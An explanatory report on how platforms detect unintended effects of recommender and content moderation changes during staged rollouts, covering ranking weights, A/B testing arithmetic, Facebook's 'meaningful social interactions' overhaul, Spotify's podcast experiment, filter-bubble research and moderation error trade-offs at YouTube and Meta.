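# Detecting unintended effects of recommender and content moderation systems during staged rollout

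## What are these systems, and how is a change to them released in stages?

Social networks, video sites and other online platforms use two kinds of system to control what people see. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a feed. A content moderation system consists of the rules, classifiers and human reviewers used to remove, restrict or label posts and accounts. Engineers change both constantly, often by adjusting a single number in a formula. Because nobody can fully predict how millions of people will respond, large platforms commonly use a staged rollout, in which they release a change to growing shares of users and decide at each stage whether to continue, stop or reverse it.

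### How a platform builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its feed is among the easier ones to describe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version assembles the "For You" feed. When a user opens it, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers, found through models of users' interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would respond to each candidate. Filters drop posts that are too old, already seen or apparently unsafe, and a final step mixes in advertisements. LinkedIn's feed has much the same structure, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). On Instagram, the last ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates per request, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues,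 2026).

All three platforms order posts by a weighted sum of predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take some action on the post, such as liking it, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Some of Instagram's predictions are quantities instead, such as expected seconds of viewing. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen predicted actions. Blocking or muting the author and reporting the post have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

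Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the formula's predictions are forecasts, while its weights are the platform's judgment of what each action is worth. Engineers can check a forecast against what users went on to do, but they cannot use logs of past behaviour to establish that a reply deserves 27 times the weight of a like. The code X released in 2023 used that ratio, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply figure was cut to 5.0.

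Three invented posts illustrate how large an effect such a cut can have, assuming that only these three actions count and only the reply weight changes.

| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political provocation | 4% | 1% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| Local news report | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 0.463 | 0.250 |
| Photograph of a dog | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.435 | 0.350 |

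The old weight ranks the provocative post first and the dog post last. The new weight reverses the order, even though the posts, users and predictions are the same. A real score has more terms, so the change in order would be less neat, but the example shows why a one-line edit needs a test.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already updated its published file once since releasing it. Chen and colleagues write that adding a term to the formula at Instagram is a configuration change, which engineers can ship within hours and revert just as fast. The engineers tune the weights jointly, so a new term also shifts the balance among all the existing ones.

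### How a moderation system turns a probability into an action

Moderation starts from a prediction too. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes this process at the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One model estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Usually, a threshold determines which action follows from the prediction. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in a system that screens for low-quality content at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Items that score below the threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

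Other systems use two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses a scheme in which software decides cases with high or low scores and people review the uncertain ones in between. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, the software removes a post scoring 0.95, leaves up one scoring 0.1, and sends one scoring 0.6 to a reviewer. If the thresholds are set further apart, people judge more of the posts, which takes more of reviewers' time.

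Raising the threshold for removal reduces false positives, which are permitted posts or accounts that the system treats as violations, but leaves more real violations in place. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. In early 2025 it raised its automated thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems and sometimes required several layers of review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (the share of views that went to such content) rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to more sharing of such material and partly to its own effort to reduce mistakes. The published figures cannot separate these two causes because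 they compare two periods, and several things changed between them.

### Unintended effects and their sources

An unintended effect is a consequence of a change that its designers did not aim for, whether harmful, harmless or welcome. Some unintended effects are foreseeable. For example, a team that raises the threshold for removing content can expect more violations to stay up, but that increase is unintended because it is not why they raised the threshold.

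Some of these effects come from coding faults. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a trial of a minor design change on Microsoft News in which a configuration error removed the search box for both the users who got the new design and the comparison group. Satisfaction and engagement fell sharply in both groups, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The team found it only by comparing them with users outside the experiment. Faults affect moderation too. Meta attributed a drop in its action against organised hate on Facebook in early 2025 to a bug.

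In other cases the code works as written but the objective is wrong. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality terms, including the ones that push down clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more post views. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A team whose objective was a month's activity would have concluded that the quality terms were a mistake.

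Effects can also come from people adjusting to the change. Within days of X's August 2026 disclosures, trade press articles such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) were explaining how to work within the system. If creators learn that replies count heavily, some will write posts designed to draw replies, and a reply then becomes worse evidence that a post was worth showing. Users adjust too, sometimes to the platform's benefit. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook limited its notifications to relevant ones, time spent on the platform fell at first but exceeded the comparison group's after a year.

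The last source is retraining. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* describes a model that is trained on three weeks of data and then on new data every day. A change to what people see can alter their behaviour, which then becomes training data for the model. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Among users who got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Their use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

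Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, learned of this demand from the campaign, and then recommended more such content. Random assignment makes the increase itself hard to dispute. Their explanation is less certain because it relies on patterns in the platform's logs, but it does account for why the effect outlasted the videos.

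Moderation models have a similar problem. At Pinterest, reviewers label the items that the model escalates but only a sample of those it passes. Gao and colleagues warn that naively retraining on these labels can amplify the model's blind spots.

### The A/B test

Platforms run A/B tests to learn whether a change caused an effect. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the new version (the treatment) or the old one (the control), so the two groups should differ only by chance and by the change. The treatment effect is the difference the new version causes in an outcome. The simplest estimate of it is the outcome's average in the treatment group minus its average in the control group.

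Luck never quite disappears, so the estimate comes with a margin of error. Take an invented platform with 10 million users whose engineers want to cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0, as in the table above, to calm arguments. Suppose that in any week 2.0% of users on the old version leave and do not return the week after, and that the new version raises this to 2.1%, because fewer conversations give people less reason to come back. For shares like these, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the estimate, is

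√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who leave in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 100,000 users in each group, the margin is 0.12 percentage points, wider than the effect of 0.1. A test of that size would detect the harm only about one time in three. With a million users in each group the margin shrinks to 0.04 points, and the test would almost always detect it. Ten times the users cut the margin only by a factor of about three, which is why small effects need very large tests.

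The opposite mistake is a false alarm. At the usual 5% standard, a team that watches 100 measures of a harmless change should expect about five of them to look significant. Microsoft describes a change to how its Edge browser stored data internally, which users should not have noticed. The test still showed a decline in a key engagement measure that luck alone would produce about once in a hundred tests. One of the company's checks in such cases is to compare the same two groups before the change. If they already differed, the change probably did not cause the decline.

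Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 of these tests a year. They based this on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from industry, and on public statements by companies. Microsoft has reported running about 100,000 a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and a 2019 survey of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or longer. Yet the experts at the workshop agreed that companies care most about results over quarters and years, which tests of ordinary length cannot observe.

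### One change, stage by stage

Engineers would first test the hypothetical cut to the reply weight offline, by taking last week's requests from the logs and recomputing every score with the new weight. This exposes crashes and gross errors, and it shows which posts would rise or fall. They might notice that small discussion groups lose half their places near the top of the feed. They cannot learn from this test how people would respond to the new ranking, because the logs contain reactions only to what the old ranking displayed.

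The next stage is shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live traffic and the platform records its decisions without acting on them. Engineers see whether it is fast enough and whether live data differ from the logs. Gao and colleagues report that Pinterest ran its screening model this way for three weeks. A moderation team learns more from shadow mode than a ranking team does, because reviewers can judge decisions that were never enforced but can't tell whether a feed that nobody saw would have brought its user back the next week. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing a new system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before the system takes any real action.

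Many companies then try the change on staff and volunteers. Microsoft uses such groups to catch obvious faults but warns against assuming that the public will respond as they do. It then releases the change to 1% of traffic, then 5%, then 10%, and measures the effects again at each step. On the invented platform, the 1% release puts 100,000 people on the new weight, with an equal number as controls. A broken button or a collapse in use would show up within days, but the 0.1-point rise in departures would probably go unnoticed.

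At 10%, the rise in departures becomes detectable. If the team has made departures a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set margin even if the main measure improves, it may end the release there under rules fixed in advance. Effects on smaller subsets of users remain hard to detect. If 1% of users speak a particular language, each group would include only 10,000 of them, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the team would usually miss a rise in departures three times the average.

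Moderation changes also go through live tests. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports A/B experiments with a video moderation system on 12 kinds of issue. The number of enforcement actions rose by 41.27% on average, and precision, the share of actions that were correct, improved by 19.16%. Both figures describe the system's decisions, so a team has to measure separately whether creators who lost videos then posted less.

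Full launch exposes the change to conditions that no small release can reproduce. Creators now have a reason to adapt, and the model trains almost entirely on behaviour that the new ranking shaped. Users also affect one another, so the effect on everyone can differ from the effect measured on a few. But full launch removes the control group unless the platform keeps a holdout, a random group that stays on the old version after everyone else gets the change. If the invented platform had launched its new weight, a 1% holdout kept for six months could have shown whether the extra departures faded or grew.

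If the results are bad, the remaining option is a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version. Rolling back a ranking weight takes hours. This restores the formula, but it doesn't undo the habits creators have formed in the meantime or change the data the model has already learned from. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the extra viewing continued for weeks after the platform stopped boosting the videos.

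## What unintended effects do changes to recommender systems produce?

A ranking change can show viewers posts they dislike or a narrower range of posts. It can cause creators to lose their audience or push them to post whatever now ranks well. If enough creators respond, it can also alter what information reaches the public, including people who never use the platform. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed affected viewers, creators and possibly the wider public, and leaked documents make it an unusually well-recorded case.

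### How a ranking objective goes wrong

Engineers can't observe whether a post was worth someone's time, so they reward something they can count, such as comments. People comment on posts they enjoy, but also on posts that infuriate them, and a model that predicts comments accurately will promote both. Viewers then see more arguments, although nobody wanted that. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) covers a study which found that X's ranking favours posts designed to provoke.

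Feeds can narrow because a model that recommends whatever a person is most likely to play next tends to stay close to what that person, or similar people, played before. Even if each suggestion is good, together they can reduce the range of things the person tries.

Boosting one kind of post in a feed demotes the others, because there are few places near the top, and the creators of the demoted posts lose reach. When Facebook announced its 2018 change, Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote that more posts from friends and family would mean "less public content", as Nieman Lab reported. Creators who lose reach see which of their posts still do well and make more like them. These new posts go to all their followers, whichever version of the ranking those followers have, and often to other sites as well, so a change to one platform's formula could affect the public at large.

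### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. According to internal documents seen by Rachel Metz of CNN Business, the company quickly devised a response that December and launched it early in 2018. It rebuilt the News Feed around a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, publicly described the aim as more connecting with people and less consuming media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drew on internal documents showing that the company was also motivated by fear that users might eventually leave altogether.

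Under MSI, a like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own company's posts, a list of things white people say. It had drawn 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Facebook scored hostile comments the same way as friendly ones. If every comment counted as significant and no share included text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

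The change did well on the company's main measures. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Yet when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. The researchers attributed much of this to reshares, which the new formula weighted heavily. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

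Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned they might. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. These figures only compare two periods, so other causes may have contributed to the declines, but Topix's former chief executive said Facebook had been its main source of visitors.

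Creators' responses were harder to foresee. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that, although they tried to avoid them, "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. All of these witnesses had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on it for traffic, and a party that campaigns negatively may prefer to blame an algorithm. Still, the Polish team was giving an unflattering account of its own conduct.

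Data from outside Facebook are consistent with this account but don't prove it. NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, reported in 2019 that divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages, according to Nieman Lab (2021). *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that by the first half of 2019, posts by local Republican parties were getting twice as many total shares as those by local Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Twitter showed no such rise, which makes a general shift in political mood a weaker explanation. Reuning cautioned that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

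### What Facebook later altered

Facebook spent the next several years revising these weights. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to trace the clearest example, the value of the "angry" emoji. Since 2017 every emoji reaction had counted as five likes. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and in 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Facebook cut all reactions to four likes in 2018, dropped a 2019 plan to weight emotions differently worldwide, cut all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and set "angry" to zero that September.

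Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, a welcome surprise after years of resistance to the proposal. Activity probably held steady because anger was rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, the angry clicks would have added only about 3% to what likes contributed. Removing them would barely change the total across all posts, but it would greatly change the scores of the posts that attracted them.

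The documents also describe how high ranking scores could make a moderation penalty ineffective. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could halve its score. Most posts scored a few hundred, so halving usually pushed them well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Even after halving, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

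Another fix was to reduce "downstream MSI", a term that promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff proposed going further. According to Hagey and Horwitz, an internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the same measure that had caused the trouble.

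Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, describe how Facebook changed its ranking of political posts, starting in 2021 with a small percentage of users in a few countries. Facebook then put less weight on predicted comments and shares for these posts, and applied this change worldwide in July 2022. Surveyed users said they saw less of the content they did not find valuable.

In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board told Facebook staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out ...* Established news outlets cover such topics heavily, so the penalty fell hardest on them. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising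 tool fell. The share of American users who thought the platform was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* reported that engagement fell by 40% to 60% for outlets such as CNN and Fox News. Facebook had tried the measure in the United States and Canada and planned to extend it in summer 2022, but Zuckerberg ended it by the end of June.

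Meta changed direction again in January 2025, when it announced that it would show more political posts from people and pages that users follow (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, commits it to treating politics more like any other subject. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, psychoftech argued that the ranking changes were probably more important than the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, which was announced at the same time and drew most of the public attention. It cited an estimate of only 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020.

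### More listening, narrower listening

The Facebook documents mostly describe what happened after a change, with no untouched group for comparison. Spotify, the audio streaming service, provides better evidence on narrowing because it ran a randomised test. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed this test, which covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify and ran for two weeks in April and May 2019. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. The control group got the podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country. The treatment group got suggestions from a model that predicted each person's taste in podcasts from demographic information and the music they had played.

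Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%. The absolute numbers were small, at roughly eight streams per 100 users in the control group and ten in the treatment group. Almost all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts.

To measure the variety in each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s_c ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of the person's streams in category c, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, and someone who splits them equally among three categories scores 1.10. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.51% lower in the treatment group.

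But variety across listeners went up. The distance between a person's mix of categories and the average listener's mix was 5.96% greater in the treatment group. The two results are compatible. Suppose four people each split their time equally between comedy and news. If two of them switch entirely to comedy and the other two entirely to news, each person's listening becomes narrower while the differences between people grow.

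The 11.51% figure compares groups of listeners that were not quite alike, because personalisation drew in people who would not otherwise have streamed anything. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for users who would have listened under either version, and it also showed a drop. Personalising the row of suggestions also affected streams that started elsewhere in the app, such as from a search. Those streams rose by 10.47%, and their variety fell by 3.31%. A team that counted only clicks on the new row would have missed both changes.

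It is less clear that the narrowing did any harm. A person who discovers a love of true crime and stops sampling other categories may be happy. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier Spotify research in which users with varied listening were less likely to leave, but that study was observational, and loyal customers may simply listen more widely. Not every recommender system narrows what people consume. In a field experiment that Lee and Hosanagar published in 2019, recommendations left the variety of each person's consumption unchanged or slightly higher and made different people's consumption more alike, the reverse of the Spotify result. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. A platform therefore has to test its own system to learn the direction of the effect.

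### Filter bubbles

A person is in a filter bubble when personalisation shows them mostly material that matches their existing tastes or views. The evidence that people's feeds are one-sided is much stronger than the evidence that one-sided feeds change what people believe, but public debate tends to combine the two claims.

A collaboration between academics and Meta examined both on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Michigan Public (2023) reported its finding that liberals and conservatives on Facebook live in separate political news bubbles, more so than elsewhere online. Yet the researchers could not detect the expected harm when they altered people's feeds. They showed some users less content from like-minded sources, removed reshared posts for others, and gave others a feed in order of time. None of this changed political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's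 *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

These experiments have a weakness, which Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Part of the comparison was therefore between a chronological feed and this altered algorithm. This matters most for the finding on exposure to misinformation. It is less clear that the changes would hide a large effect on attitudes, especially as two of the interventions did not involve a chronological feed.

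Other evidence counts against the strongest fears. Research cited in Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* found that people who consume extreme content mostly seek it out, and that only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, though that would still be four million out of a billion recommendations. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large surveys, which questioned the same Americans repeatedly, with records of what they did online. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was observational and covered the 2020 election and the pandemic, so it provides little evidence about more recent versions of these feeds.

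In a 2026 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the platform's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. Ranking can therefore change attitudes, at least on some platforms and some questions, but the experiments do not support the idea that it reliably radicalises the average user.

### Does ranking change what people produce?

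Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research of this kind leaves out a second effect, which is that ranking changes what people post. People learn which messages spread under a ranking system, and over time this changes the supply of messages for everyone. Clementson calls ranking by engagement a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection. On this view, a feed might persuade hardly anyone in three months and still fill the platform with worse material.

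This is why reassuring experiments may be inconclusive. In the 2020 studies, people with altered feeds still saw posts by publishers and politicians who were writing for Facebook's ordinary algorithm. If that algorithm had already made political posts angrier, both groups would have seen the angrier posts, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. An A/B test of a new ranking has the same limitation, because publishers don't rewrite their posts for a ranking that only 1% of their readers see.

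The argument holds only if creators respond to ranking and their response makes what they produce worse. Models and simulations support both steps. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio modelled how users' behaviour and what the ranking makes visible affect each other, and found that boosting likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. In the *CHASE* simulation (2026), one language model ranked documents, another rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. After 20 rounds, the features that the ranking rewarded had become a poorer guide to quality, even though the ranking model never changed. The size of this effect varied widely between the six subject areas.

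Some theoretical results are less intuitive. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, simulated creators competing for exposure and found that they clustered around content with broad appeal when the system explored more, recommending less predictably. Adding exploration to give users more variety could therefore leave less variety to recommend. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a platform that cannot tell how able its creators are. Such a platform does best to concentrate attention on the stronger ones, which can drive out entire categories of content. Models like these show that such effects are possible, but they can't show how large the effects are on a real platform, because researchers built the modeled creators to respond to incentives.

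Field evidence is more limited. The doubling of Republican shares fits Clementson's account, but shares measure how widely posts spread, and Facebook's formula could have increased them even if the parties had not changed what they wrote. The Polish party's estimate is more direct evidence because it concerns what the party wrote, but it is one team's recollection. Creators also often guess at how the ranking works. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of a popular Reddit feed, notes that YouTube creators adjust their work "blindly" to suit an algorithm they cannot see, so what they produce may reflect rumours about the ranking as much as the ranking itself.

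The political scientist Kevin Munger argues instead that the largest effect on social media is the feedback audiences give to producers. If so, creators would seek their audience's approval under almost any ranking, and changing the weights would alter their output less than Clementson's argument implies. The two explanations are hard to separate because ranking determines how large an audience can give feedback. Clementson's claim is plausible and insiders at Facebook support it, but nobody has yet measured the effect well enough to say how much of today's supply of misinformation comes from ranking.

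Platforms act as though creators respond to ranking changes. *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 YouTube changed the ranking of Shorts, its short videos, to favour original work and reduce the reach of accounts that repost other people's clips. The loss of reach is intended, but it also gives reposters a reason to make copied clips look original. Facebook users found a similar way to game the ranking under MSI. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

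## What unintended effects do changes to content moderation produce?

Most changes to a moderation system trade false positives against missed violations. Because violations are rare, a tiny drop in accuracy can produce many mistakes. People then respond to them by appealing, changing how they write or leaving.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose users of a platform publish 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, break a rule. A classifier catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts. It therefore flags 9,500 violations and 99,900 permitted posts, so under 9% of its flags are correct. This happens even though the classifier rarely misjudges a post, because permitted posts outnumber violations 999 to 1.

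Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on three numbers:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When very few posts break a rule, a small increase in the share of permitted posts that a classifier wrongly flags can have a large effect. If an update raises that share from 1% to 1.1%, the share of all posts that the classifier judges correctly falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%. Yet the update adds 9,990 wrong flags, more than the number of violations the classifier finds.

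The balance between wrong flags and missed violations depends on the classifier's threshold. The second row below shows the classifier just described, and the other rows show invented but plausible results of moving its threshold.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 499,500 | 2% |
| Original | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 9% |
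| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,990 | 44% |
| Very high | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

The best threshold in the table depends on what happens to flagged posts. The original threshold may suit a system that only sends them to reviewers, if there are enough reviewers. Checking its 109,400 flags at 30 seconds each would take about 900 hours. If the system deletes flagged posts automatically, the same threshold would remove more than ten permitted posts for every violation.

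### Unequal errors

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. Classifiers learn from posts that people have labelled, and if the labellers mistake a dialect's ordinary slang for abuse, the classifier will repeat their mistake. It will also tend to make more errors in dialects and languages for which it had few training examples. Suppose a tenth of the permitted posts above are in such a dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of them. If it wrongly flags only 0.78% of the others, the overall rate is still 1%, so a team monitoring only that rate would not notice the problem.

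Rules for suspending accounts can widen the gap. If the platform suspends anyone who gets three flags in a month, and everyone publishes 50 permitted posts in that time, it would suspend about 19% of the dialect's speakers and 0.7% of everyone else, assuming the mistakes are independent. The suspension rates would differ 27-fold, while the error rates differ nearly fourfold.

Facebook employees found a smaller disparity in mid-2019, when they tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those who appeared to be white. Employees told NBC News, which reported the case in 2020, that managers ordered them to stop the research and not share it with colleagues. Instagram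 then launched a revised version of the rules. Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm* reported that the company barred staff from testing that version for racial bias.

Facebook called the researchers' method flawed. Alex Schultz, its vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored the research and said it had set extra standards to make such work rigorous and ethical. The criticism of the method has some force, because the researchers inferred race from behaviour and a difference in suspensions between groups is not necessarily a difference in mistakes. To check for mistakes, reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of suspended accounts from each group. These weaknesses justified a better test, but Facebook launched the revised rules without one, so nobody could say whether the revision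 had fixed the problem.

Other internal evidence made it plausible that moderation errors affected groups unequally. Facebook's policy treated attacks on white people and attacks on Black people alike. According to Gizmodo, a chart from July 2019 showed that the automated tools removed a higher proportion of hate speech against white people than users reported, and a lower proportion of hate speech against Black, Jewish and transgender people. So a formally neutral policy led the tools to remove many remarks that few people objected to, while missing many that users found offensive.

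Outsiders had little chance of discovering this. Civil rights auditors that Facebook hired in 2018 said the company never told them the details of research showing that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities, the Press Herald reported. Instagram later introduced "model cards", a questionnaire that makes teams consider possible bias before they launch a model, according to its *Equity updates*. MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) reported that in November 2021 Facebook said it would study whether its platforms treated users differently by race.

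### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company had when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home in March 2020. It could remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up, or it could let software remove many videos without human review. YouTube chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety.

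After YouTube shifted away from human moderators, its removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about 1.4% of those it removed. That is close to a minimum for the number of mistakes, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Roughly half of those appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals, since people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. The true number of mistakes could fall anywhere in a wide range. Some of them probably did little harm, as 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube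 removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

The company had foreseen the extra false positives and tried to limit their effects. It assigned more staff to appeals and generally did not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a creator, for videos that no person had reviewed. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reported that the company was bringing reviewers back by September. This only partly reversed the change, because software still accounted for most removals. Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, said people were needed for subtler judgments on subjects such as hate speech and medical misinformation.

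Appeals alone are an unreliable measure of moderation mistakes because their number also depends on whether users can appeal. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram users appealed around 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content. In the second quarter, Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts and recorded no appeals, according to the digital rights group EFF. Facebook and Instagram had severely limited appeals during the pandemic, and so lost their usual means of finding and correcting errors.

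### Meta's looser enforcement since 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Besides raising its thresholds, it began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations, and kept its automated searches mainly for illegal content and serious harm. A classifier's flags are more often correct when violations are more common among the posts it checks. If a fifth of reported posts break a rule, 96% of the flags from the classifier in the example above would be correct, compared with 9% when it scans everything. In practice the share would be somewhat lower, because reported posts are harder to judge. However, violations nobody reports stay up, including those in groups whose members approve of them.

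Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that moderation mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published that December, puts global precision at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also calculates that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 of all the posts and other items people publish. Both the precision figures and this removal rate are compatible with many mistakes, since one in 1,000 of 100 billion items would be 100 million.

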